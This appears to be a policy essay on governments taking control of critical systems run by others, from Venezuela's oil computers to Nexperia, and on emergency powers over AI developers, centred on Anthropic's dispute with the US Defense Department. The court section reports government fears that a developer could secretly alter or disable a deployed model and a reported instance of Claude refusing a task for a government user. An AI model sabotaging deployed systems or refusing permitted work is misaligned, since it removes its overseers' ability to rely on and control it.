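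The government replied that intervention was a last resort, for companies that could not or would not deal with an attack themselves. In June 2021 Rachel Noble, then head of the Signals Directorate, gave a parliamentary committee the example of a nationally known company that had been attacked. Her agency learned of the attack from the news, and when it offered help, the company's lawyers became involved. Two weeks later the agency could still give only general advice, and the company's network was still down. Three months after that, attackers infected the network again. The committee recommended that Parliament pass the intervention powers quickly and leave less urgent parts of the bill until later.

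Noble's example strongly supports information directions, since her main complaint was that the company would not share what it knew. It supports letting her staff operate the systems less well. The Directorate probably knows more than most companies about how hackers behave, but a water company's engineers know which pump will fail if someone restarts the wrong server. The law partly addresses this by letting officials require those engineers to help, which should work with an unwilling company. But a company that is unable to respond may have no such engineers left. Officials would then be working on an unfamiliar system alone, which would probably be harder still if AI were running it.

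Requiring an action to be technically feasible does not remove this risk, because officials may not know enough to judge what is feasible. Rehearsing with the company before any attack would help more. The same Act lets the government require operators of the most important systems to take part in cyber security exercises.

There is no public record of the Signals Directorate intervening under the Act. The power may still be useful if its existence makes companies cooperate sooner. But in September 2022 hackers stole the personal details of millions of customers of Optus, a telephone company, and the home affairs minister, Clare O'Neil, later called the 2021 law "bloody useless" for dealing with the aftermath. The law could help the government stop an attack in progress, but it gave ministers little power to deal with the consequences, such as by helping banks protect people whose identity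 documents had been stolen.

Parliament amended the law in November 2024. Ministers can now authorize information and action directions to deal with other serious incidents, such as floods or physical attacks, and their consequences. The Signals Directorate can still intervene only in cyber incidents.

### Britain's power to direct operators

The British government introduced its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025. The House of Commons debated it at second reading on January 6, 2026, and a committee of MPs examined it in February. Parliament may have changed the details since, and ministers cannot use the new powers until they are law and in force.

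As introduced, the bill would let a minister direct a regulated organization when a threat to its network or computer systems put national security at risk. The minister would have to judge the direction necessary for national security and proportionate to its aim. The bill covers essential services such as energy, water and transport, and would add large data centers and companies that manage other businesses' computer systems. The government said a minister could, for example, order an organization to strengthen its monitoring or isolate a high-risk system. An organization that disobeyed could be fined up to £17 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

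The bill has no equivalent of Australia's step-in power. A minister could require an operator to bring in outside experts, but the operator would still have to do the work. If it could not, a fine would not restore the service, and ministers would need another law, such as Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act, to send in their own people.

In October 2022 British ministers used the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 to order 35 telephone companies to phase out equipment from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer. The companies had to remove it from the core of their networks by the end of 2023 and from 5G by the end of 2027. BT, one of the largest, had been working on the change since 2020 but still missed the 2023 deadline for part of its older network.

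## States that held the asset but not its systems, 2002 to 2026

Australian officials have apparently never used their power to operate a company's computers, so the best evidence of what happens when a government controls an asset but not its systems comes from disputes in other countries. In Venezuela, San Francisco, Ukraine and the Netherlands, public authorities owned, occupied or had legal power over an asset that other people knew how to run, and they struggled to operate it. Germany had much less trouble when it took over a Russian-owned gas company in 2022.

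### Venezuela's oil company and its computers

Venezuela owned its oil company, Petróleos de Venezuela (PDVSA), when the company's employees joined a national strike against President Hugo Chávez in December 2002. But PDVSA owned only 40 percent of INTESA, the joint venture that ran its computers. An American contractor, Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), owned the other 60 percent. PDVSA had moved its information technology staff into INTESA in 1997. OPIC's *Memorandum of Determinations* (2004), a ruling by the US government agency that had insured SAIC's investment, records that PDVSA provided 95 percent of INTESA's revenue and that 80 percent of INTESA's employees worked in PDVSA's buildings.

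The partners were already separating when the strike began. Their service contract had expired in June 2002, and INTESA kept working while they argued over the price of SAIC's shares. On November 29, three days before the strike, they agreed on a contingency plan under which INTESA would maintain critical services by remote access.

On December 11 PDVSA's president, Ali Rodríguez, ordered INTESA to deactivate all the remote access codes and do the work on site. But the strike had disrupted transport, and soldiers and security guards were turning INTESA's employees away from the buildings. The next day PDVSA's information technology manager, Carlos Martínez, asked colleagues for examples of the damage so that he could get the order reversed, but Rodríguez refused. The military then took over INTESA's premises and effectively shut down PDVSA's computer systems. PDVSA worked manually until it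 could restore them.

Venezuela's oil output fell from about 3 million barrels a day in November to around 600,000 in January, by US government estimates. The loss of workers probably contributed more to the fall than the computer failure. About 18,000 of PDVSA's 33,000 workers left or lost their jobs, and the company could not have run its oilfields and refineries normally without them even if every computer had worked. The strike collapsed in early February. Using loyal employees, retired workers, contractors and soldiers, PDVSA raised production to about 2.5 million barrels a day by the spring, according to outside estimates, though the government claimed more than 3 million.

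The computer systems took longer to recover. On January 8 PDVSA demanded the administrator codes for its main business software. Four days later more than 1,000 INTESA employees signed a resolution to stop work, citing the loss of access and intimidation by soldiers. Chávez announced on January 19 that about 100 others had joined military personnel in moving INTESA's operations back to PDVSA. By June PDVSA had taken over all of INTESA's work or given it to other contractors.

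Chávez said he had needed to isolate INTESA because its staff were shutting down PDVSA's networks remotely. If they were, cutting their access was a reasonable defense, even if the consequences were serious. OPIC found no evidence of sabotage in hundreds of pages of letters, emails and technical logs, and thought the accusation was inconsistent with PDVSA's repeated demands that INTESA keep providing full service. It concluded that Venezuela had expropriated SAIC's investment from the day Rodríguez ordered the codes deactivated, even though SAIC still held its shares.

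Lorenzetti reports in *PDVSA seeks arbitration to settle INTESA expropriation dispute* that OPIC paid SAIC $6 million. PDVSA wanted an independent international arbitrator to decide the matter instead. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *OPIC refutes PDVSA complaints over INTESA insurance claim*, PDVSA's lawyer objected that nobody had independently audited the joint venture.

The ruling cost OPIC money, so the agency had no financial motive to side with SAIC. But OPIC was part of a government that Chávez accused of conspiring against him, and SAIC had supplied much of the evidence. The ruling is good evidence that Venezuela never substantiated the charge of sabotage, but weaker evidence that no INTESA employee interfered with the systems. The finding of expropriation is more secure, because Chávez had said on the record that he was "nationalizing the brains of our oil industry." He had deprived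 SAIC of its business in a day by blocking some logins, but PDVSA took about six months to replace INTESA's work.

### San Francisco's passwords

San Francisco owned FiberWAN, the fiber-optic network that connected city departments, but one employee, Terry Childs, was its only administrator. On July 9, 2008 the city suspended him, and he refused to give his managers working passwords for the network's core equipment. He argued that parts of the configuration were his intellectual property and that the managers might disclose the passwords, according to Shaw Law Group's *Court of Appeal* (2013). He had also stored them so that a power cut would erase them, so the city could not simply switch the equipment off and start again.

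FiberWAN continued to carry traffic without Childs, but the city could not make changes to it. According to the appeal court's opinion, quoted by Courthouse News, the city could not appoint another administrator, block his access, connect new departments or check whether anyone had tampered with the network. The danger would have grown with time, since every network eventually needs repairs.

Police arrested Childs on July 12, and a judge set bail at $5 million. He withheld the passwords for another nine days, then gave them to Mayor Gavin Newsom at a secretly arranged meeting in jail, according to CRN's *San Francisco Prosecutor Exposes City Passwords*. His lawyer said Newsom was the only official he trusted. Jail alone had not been enough to make Childs talk, though it may have made him more willing.

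Prosecutors then unintentionally supported part of his argument by putting passwords for the city's remote login service into a public court file. When the city changed them, its employees could not log in remotely until they reconfigured their software. CIO's *Sorting out the facts in the Terry Childs case* calls this the first failure of the city's network since the arrest.

A jury convicted Childs in 2010 of denying computer services to an authorized user. In *P. v. Childs* (2013), the California Court of Appeal upheld his four-year sentence and an order to pay more than $1.4 million. Childs conceded that he might owe about $380,000 for the 12-day lockout, but disputed the $1.1 million that the city later spent on security. The court held him liable for both. It reasoned that the city had to pay for extensive new security work even after getting the passwords, because the city could no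 longer trust the network he had built.

### The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant

Russian troops captured the six-reactor Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in southern Ukraine, the largest in Europe, on March 4, 2022. Within days, Ukraine's nuclear regulator told the International Atomic Energy Agency that the plant's managers needed the Russian commander's approval for every action, including technical decisions about the reactors. Ukrainian operators stayed at the controls even after Russia claimed ownership that October.

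Russian engineers understood the reactors' basic Soviet-era design but were less familiar with changes Ukraine had made since, including the use of American fuel in some reactors. The plant was also connected to Ukraine's grid, so any electricity it generated went mainly to the country Russia was fighting.

Russia could give the operators orders at gunpoint, but frightened and exhausted operators were more likely to make mistakes, and an accident would have endangered the soldiers too. It therefore pressured the staff to become Russian employees. Russian forces detained the plant's director, Ihor Murashov, on September 30, 2022, and released him a few days later outside the territory they held. Many of the remaining workers gave in and signed Russian contracts.

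From February 1, 2024, the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant's new Russian operating company barred anyone still employed by Energoatom, Ukraine's state nuclear company. The IAEA reported that the Russian operator then had 4,500 employees and was considering 940 applications. About 12,000 people had worked at the plant before the war. Russia now had staff who answered to it but had excluded some of the people who knew the reactors best.

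The last working reactor stopped generating on September 11, 2022, and three years later none had restarted, partly because of a shortage of staff. Fighting had also repeatedly cut the power lines, and the destruction of the Kakhovka dam in June 2023 had drained the reservoir that supplied the plant's cooling water. In autumn 2025 the site relied on emergency diesel generators for about a month. A shut-down reactor still needs cooling and constant supervision, but it needs far fewer staff than one producing electricity. By late 2025 Russia had shown that it could keep the reactors safely shut down under very difficult conditions, but not that it could run the plant as a power station.

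### The Dutch order over Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple, inexpensive chips for cars and consumer electronics. It is based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, and the Chinese company Wingtech owns it. It makes most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain, then ships them to Asia, where workers cut them into chips, then package and test them. In 2025 about 70 percent of the chips it made in Europe went to China for packaging, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia warns of China chip risks* (2025).

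On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order to Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, which the government had last used in 1952. Karremans explained in written answers to two members of parliament that the Act lets ministers forbid or require changes to goods and production equipment, prohibit their consumption, and require maintenance (Kouwenhouven, Saris and Karremans (2025), in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*), but it does not let a minister run the company.

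Karremans was worried about Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who was also Wingtech's controlling shareholder. He said Zhang was improperly moving equipment, money and know-how to a foreign business that Zhang largely owned, and planned to close or shrink the European sites once he had moved enough. The order let Karremans block decisions that threatened production or knowledge in Europe. He told parliament that the order was expressly not a takeover and that he was only a supervisor, according to Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025).

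Nexperia's other directors went to court the next day. On October 7 the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles company disputes, suspended Zhang, appointed a director with a deciding vote and put all but one of the shares under an independent administrator. Wingtech's subsidiary still owned the shares but could no longer use them to control the company. The court did not rely on Karremans's order, and its measures gave the new management much more power than the order had.

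That power did not extend to China. On October 4 the Chinese government began requiring a license for exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Two weeks later the Chinese unit told its employees to take instructions only from managers in China, as Caixin's *Nexperia's China Unit Tells Staff to Ignore Dutch Head Office* (2025) reported. The unit also opened its own bank accounts, told customers to pay into them and took the company seals, according to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025). A seal generally binds a Chinese company as a signature binds a Western one, so whoever holds it can do business in the company's name.

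On October 29, Nexperia's headquarters suspended direct deliveries of wafers to the Chinese plant, partly because the Chinese unit would not pay for them, according to TrendForce (2025). This put pressure on the unit but also worsened the shortage for Nexperia's customers. Nissan and Honda cut production, and the car parts maker Bosch shortened factory hours, according to The Jerusalem Post. The pressure on the Chinese unit did not last, because by the end of the year it had announced that it had enough Chinese-made wafers for all of 2026, according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*.

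Exports resumed after the United States and China announced an agreement on November 1. On November 19, Karremans suspended his seven-week-old order, citing China's measures to restore the supply of chips, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). In his letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, he said that Nexperia still had to tell him about transfers of equipment and knowledge between its sites.

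### Two companies by late 2026

The order may well have achieved its narrow purpose. Karremans said that without it Nexperia's European production would soon have disappeared. Nobody can test this prediction, because the order was meant to prevent that outcome. But in February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber found valid reasons to doubt that Nexperia had been properly run, including indications that Zhang had restricted European managers' powers and announced their dismissal. The court ordered an investigation and kept its own measures in place (Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*).

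Karremans said the order was meant to let normal production and exports continue, and that officials had considered various scenarios beforehand. They either underestimated how China would react or accepted the risk. He denied that American officials had played any part in his decision. The United States had told the Dutch government that Zhang should be replaced if Nexperia was to avoid trade restrictions, according to a court filing described in ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026). Even if Karremans acted independently, Wingtech and the Chinese government had reason to see the order as part of a larger dispute.

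The two halves of Nexperia then separated their computer systems. In March 2026 the Chinese unit said that headquarters had cut its access to company systems and that it could not resume production. Nexperia (2026) replied that the Chinese managers had already created their own email addresses, removed hard disks from company laptops and moved more than 100 computers and other devices to a separate network. It admitted taking "protective IT measures" but said it had not locked any manufacturing systems and that the unit had fixed any side effects within hours. Whichever account is right, headquarters could at most interrupt the factory's work, not make the factory follow headquarters' production plan.

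At the end of August, Nexperia (2026) acknowledged that it did not control the Chinese entities and that they played no part in its operations. In November it sued Wingtech, Zhang and the Chinese unit for an estimated $2 billion, and a Dutch court granted it an injunction protecting its intellectual property in the European Union, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

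On November 11 the Enterprise Chamber barred Wingtech from obstructing Nexperia's business and told it to withdraw two claims from a lawsuit in the Chinese city of Dongguan. By Wingtech's account, most violations carry fines of €5 million each or per day, up to €300 million in total (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)). Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no effect in China. It also warned that anyone who helped breach the Chinese courts' orders could face liability there, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. Managers in Dongguan therefore face orders from both Dutch and Chinese courts, but only the Chinese courts can enforce theirs locally.

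The officials appointed by the Dutch court are now looking for investors and say they have not decided to reduce Wingtech's stake. More than a year after the split, Nexperia is still replacing the Chinese plant it lost with extra capacity in Malaysia, in the Philippines and at other manufacturers.

### Germany's trusteeship over Gazprom Germania

Gazprom Germania was the German subsidiary of Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company. Its businesses sold gas to German utilities and factories and operated the country's largest gas storage site, at Rehden in Lower Saxony. At the end of March 2022, five weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Gazprom gave up the subsidiary in an opaque transfer involving two little-known companies, one of which ordered Gazprom Germania's liquidation.

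On April 4 the economics minister, Robert Habeck, used Germany's foreign trade law to make the national energy regulator a temporary trustee. The regulator received all the shareholders' voting rights. It could appoint, dismiss and instruct the managers, who needed its consent to dispose of assets. It soon put Egbert Laege, an experienced German energy executive, in charge.

The company's employees kept working. Most were in Germany or at subsidiaries elsewhere in Europe, and they had little reason to help an owner that wanted to close the business. Banks and trading partners had been pulling back from the company because of its link to Gazprom, so a German trustee made it easier to keep trading. Gazprom had lost its votes and had none of its own people running the control rooms or trading desks.

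Russia still controlled the gas, and on May 11, 2022, it imposed sanctions on Gazprom Germania and many of its subsidiaries, which ended their Russian pipeline deliveries. To honor its contracts, the company had to buy gas elsewhere at much higher prices. The German state development bank, KfW, provided credit that eventually reached €13.8 billion. In November 2022 the government took full ownership of the company, by then renamed Securing Energy for Europe. The storage site at Rehden, almost empty in the spring, was mostly full before winter.

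The order therefore gave Germany control of the company almost immediately, but keeping it in business took a lot of public money. Germany also took over two subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft that year, and Poland took over a company linked to Gazprom, according to ClickOrlando.

### Why Germany had less trouble

| Case | What the state held | Who held the systems and skills | What failed | Time to recover | What restored control |
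|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDVSA | Full ownership of PDVSA and 40 percent of INTESA | INTESA's staff and PDVSA's strikers | Oil output and computing | A few months for most output, about six for computing | Loyal, retired and newly hired workers |
| San Francisco | Full ownership | One administrator | The city's ability to manage the network | 12 days | The administrator gave up the passwords |
| Zaporizhzhia | Military possession and a disputed claim of ownership | Ukrainian staff | Electricity generation | No reactor back in service after three years | Russian contracts and new staff, in part |
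| Nexperia | A veto for the minister, and voting control for court appointees | Local managers at the Chinese plant | Chip deliveries and unified management | Unresolved after more than a year | Chinese export licenses revived deliveries, but nothing restored control |
| Gazprom Germania | Voting rights and power over managers, then full ownership | The company's own staff | Russian gas deliveries | Control within days, replacement gas over several months | Cooperative staff and state credit |

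The opponents' place in the organization explains these results better than the strength of the state's legal position does. Venezuela and San Francisco owned their assets outright, whereas Germany at first had only a temporary trusteeship. But Germany's opponent was a foreign shareholder whose employees were content to work for someone else. British ministers benefited from the same division between owner and workforce at Scunthorpe in 2025. In the other cases, the opponents included people who ran the systems every day.

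The opponents' power also depended on how quickly the state could replace what they withheld. Childs withheld a few passwords, which he could hand over in one meeting. Germany could buy gas from other suppliers, though at a much higher price. Experienced reactor operators take years to train and a chip-packaging plant takes many months to replace, so a state cannot get either immediately at any price.

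Two of the governments also made things worse by trying to secure a system. PDVSA deactivated the remote access that its own contingency plan depended on, and San Francisco locked out its employees by changing exposed passwords. Both had understandable reasons, but officials new to a system often cannot tell which connections are dangerous and which keep the service running. On the five-part test of effective control, both governments had physical access but not enough working knowledge to use it safely.

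These five cases cannot show how often takeovers fail, because they are well known for having gone wrong or nearly so, and uneventful takeovers rarely attract attention. They also differ too much for a strict comparison, since one took place in a war zone and another in a city office. Germany's success might owe as much to its credit as to its choice of trustee.

In all five cases the resistance came from people, whom governments have long experience of dealing with. San Francisco prosecuted Childs, and its mayor persuaded him to hand over the passwords. Venezuela dismissed thousands of oil workers and found some INTESA employees willing to help. Russia offered contracts to the staff at Zaporizhzhia and replaced many of those who refused. Germany kept paying Gazprom Germania's employees. In the Nexperia dispute, where none of these methods has yet worked, the Dutch court is using fines to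 try to change the behavior of named executives.

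## Emergency powers aimed at AI developers, 2023 to 2026

The first American emergency measure aimed at AI developers was only a reporting requirement. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act's information-gathering power to make companies report on their largest AI models.

The order covered any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was above any model publicly known at the time. For models trained mainly on biological sequences the threshold was 10²³, because officials feared that such models could help someone make a pathogen. Companies had to report their training plans, the results of safety tests, and how they protected their model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them if they could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations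 a second. A cluster of that size, running perfectly, could train a model at the main threshold in under two weeks:

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days

The Commerce Department proposed a quarterly reporting rule in September 2024 but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein recalls in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that Republicans had called this use of the Act an overreach. The reports gave officials some knowledge of what companies were building, but no authority to delay, change or stop a model.

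### What Anthropic refused to allow

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, a family of AI models made by Anthropic, in 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used versions called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms for these versions allowed more than its public terms, including some offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets without a person deciding.

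In fall 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously, and that Congress had written surveillance law before AI could analyze personal data on such a scale. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) recounts this history and finds that the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used Claude.

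The department objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the department could carry out. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that officials call the company in real time when they needed an exception. Having to call would seriously constrain officials during a battle, but Michael described the proposal this way only after Anthropic had sued.

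On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the clause. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress had not passed the Act as a tool "to extort American companies," according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

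Amodei refused on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Defense Department and some other agencies six months to stop. He threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during that period. The military needed the time because it relied heavily on Claude to choose targets in its war with Iran, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He never issued an order under the Defense Production Act.

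### Two designations and two courts

On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws. The government had never before designated an American company this way, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). These laws let an agency refuse to buy from a supplier and keep the supplier's products out of its contractors' work for the agency, but they do not let officials direct a company's work. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts.

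| | Section 3252 of the defense code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotaging a system, maliciously adding unwanted functions or otherwise subverting it | Sabotaging a product, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data or otherwise manipulating it |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute has no requirement of advance notice | Before the decision, unless national security is urgent |
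| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result | Struck down on August 27, 2026 | Upheld on September 25, 2026 |

In California, the government at first argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Its lawyer Eric Hamilton told Judge Lin in March that the company might "manipulate the software" if it disliked what the military was doing. Anthropic replied with evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a copy of Claude running on the department's systems does not change by itself and that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. To change its behavior, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers would test before using.

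The government then dropped the argument about secret access and said that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin ruled that section 3252 concerns covert sabotage, not open disagreement over a contract. She also found that the government had skipped required procedures and unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In his risk assessment, Michael had complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here." The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

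The appeals court had already declined in April to suspend the other designation. It said it did not want to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict," according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it upheld that designation by two votes to one.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, attributed the risk to how Anthropic trains Claude. He wrote that the company admits to building restrictions into the model, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure that Claude would perform "as needed and intended." He rejected the free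 speech claim because, in his view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about regulating AI.

The two courts were partly describing different kinds of influence. Lin was right that Anthropic could not interfere with a copy the military already had. But a developer shapes a model's behavior before delivering it, as Katsas correctly noted, and the department's tests could not cover every situation in which Claude might refuse an order.

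The specific incidents are weaker evidence. Lin describes only one refusal, which occurred when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the public version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in the overseas operation, but nobody at the company tried to stop it, and Amodei told the department he had no objection.

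Every AI developer influences its models through training. If that influence is enough to create a supply chain risk, the government could exclude almost any of them. CCIA, a technology trade association, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision had widened the range of conduct covered and left contractors less certain of their position. Joel Thayer, a lawyer who filed a brief supporting the government, thinks Anthropic differs from other developers because it wanted to keep control over lawful military uses. After the California ruling, he argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it tries to keep such control.

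### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the September decision, disagreeing with the majority over the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. At the May hearing, she had said that words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" require a bad actor and that she saw no evidence of one, according to Law&Crime. She also called the department's action "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026).

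Each side can find support in the wording. Judges often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list, here "otherwise manipulate," in light of the specific items before it, and most of those describe hostile acts. But a supplier could extract data without malice, and Congress wrote "any person" in this law after writing "adversary" in the older one.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Law scholar Kevin Frazier thinks the judges relied too much on a dictionary and too little on what Congress had said about the threats it had in mind (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). The request was still undecided on November 20, when Samuel Morse predicted that the full court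 would probably grant it, since the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Unless the full court intervenes, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but it cannot forbid those contractors to use Claude for anything else.

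### Could a priority order force a company to retrain a model?

Hegseth did not carry out his other threat, to invoke the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided how much authority the act gives the government over an AI model. Title I, the main source of that authority, provides for priority orders and lets the president allocate a company's services "upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks national defense requires. How far the authority extends probably depends on what the president demands.

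The Pentagon already had Claude and wanted it without two restrictions. A demand for faster access to the existing product would have been an ordinary priority order. The government could argue that it was asking for the same model on different terms, and that the power to allocate services "upon such conditions" covers those terms. Anthropic could reply that it does not sell unrestricted Claude to anyone, so the government would be ordering a new product. Anthropic could then claim a supplier's usual right to refuse such an order, unless the Commerce Department directed otherwise.

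Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither argument is "a slam dunk." Rozenshtein thinks the government has a slight advantage because the allocation clause is broad. Lin's later findings help the government's case a little more, because if the two restrictions existed only in the contract, removing them would not have changed the model.

A demand to retrain Claude to remove its built-in limits would go much further, because the result would look more like a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces, notes that some federal agencies believe they can force companies to accept contracts for things the companies don't normally make. He thinks Congress would have had to grant that power clearly, and it did not. The government's best textual argument is that the Act defines "services" to include developing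 a critical technology item, which could describe retraining. But the Supreme Court's 2026 tariff ruling suggests that some justices would want plainer language for such an unusual power.

Past practice also gives the government little support. The government has never used the Act to compel a company to supply a product the company considers unsafe, according to Grantham-Philips's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. Even Thayer, who defends the department, concedes that a company may "decline its business," which an order under the Act would not allow.

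### The free speech argument

A retraining order would also raise a constitutional question. Addison Bennett, Todd Hinnen and Sarah Grant, lawyers for several civil liberties and technology groups, argued in the California case that people at Anthropic express their values when they decide what Claude will and will not do (FIRE (2026)). On this view, the government cannot make a developer remove such safeguards, just as it cannot tell a newspaper what to print. Their brief challenged the supply chain designation, but the argument applies more directly to a retraining order.

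*The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) cites another precedent, *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not require a web designer to create wedding sites that expressed a message she disagreed with. If training a model is similarly expressive work, the government could not compel a developer to train one that contradicted the developer's values.

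The argument is strongest for a model that writes essays and answers questions, and weaker for one that steers a drone or sorts surveillance data, where a court might regard the safeguards as features of a machine. Several justices also questioned in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) how much of an algorithm's output counts as its owner's speech. Katsas's ruling does not settle the matter because it concerned the government's refusal to buy a product, not an order forcing a company to make one.

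A court would probably uphold an order for priority access and might uphold one that removed contractual limits. It would probably reject an order to retrain a model unless Congress passed a clearer law. The threat of an order can affect even a company that would win in court, because disobeying an order is a crime. The company's lawyers would probably tell it to comply under protest and seek a quick injunction.

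Even a valid order might not produce a useful model. The Act does not cover employment contracts, so the researchers who knew how to retrain Claude could resign. The Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic would tamper with a model the company had supplied willingly, and it would have more reason to fear this with a model built under threat of prosecution.

### Apple and the FBI, 2016

The closest earlier dispute over compelled software began after a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The FBI recovered an iPhone one of the attackers had used but could not unlock it. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, and it imposed increasing delays between attempts. On February 16, 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to help by providing software that would remove these protections from that one phone.

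The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other powers. Apple estimated that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks to write the software. It argued that Congress had never authorized such an order, that the software would endanger other customers if it leaked, and that making programmers write code they objected to was compelled speech. The government replied that Apple could keep the software on its own premises and destroy it afterward.

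Two weeks later, in a drug case in Brooklyn, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein refused to order Apple to unlock another iPhone. He thought the government was asking for authority that Congress had chosen not to give it. No higher court resolved the disagreement. In March the FBI paid an outside group for a way into the San Bernardino phone and withdrew its request.

A president using the Defense Production Act would have a stronger case than the FBI had against Apple, because the Act expressly allows the government to compel companies to perform contracts. Retraining a model would also be a larger task than the one Apple faced. The FBI wanted Apple to disable a few known features, and it could have told at once whether the software worked. After a model is retrained, nobody can be sure that its behavior has changed as intended in every situation, or that nothing else about its behavior has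 changed.

The FBI could not write the software itself because an iPhone accepts only software carrying Apple's digital signature. Government lawyers suggested in a footnote that Apple could instead surrender its source code and signing key. The equivalent for an AI developer would be handing over the model weights so that government experts could retrain the model. The Defense Production Act's requisition title might have supported such a demand, but it has expired, so the government would now have to argue that the Act's allocation power covers it.

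In both disputes the government looked for another supplier. The FBI found one in weeks, and within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide AI to the Pentagon. Officials have little reason to test a doubtful power to compel a company they can replace that easily.

### Powers to restrict or withdraw a model

Ordering a company not to supply a model is simpler than ordering it to build one, because it requires no skilled work from an unwilling developer. The European Commission, the European Union's executive, has this kind of power over general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for their providers since August 2, 2026.

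The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and it can require access to the model, including its source code, to do so. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, meaning one that could affect the whole European market, the Commission can request measures to reduce the risk. Where necessary, it can also request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

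These are regulatory powers, so the Commission does not have to declare an emergency to use them. But the Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so the Commission could not have intervened in a dispute like the one over Claude Gov. The Commission can remove a model from the European market, but the company could still sell it elsewhere. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, a recall is unlikely to retrieve every copy.

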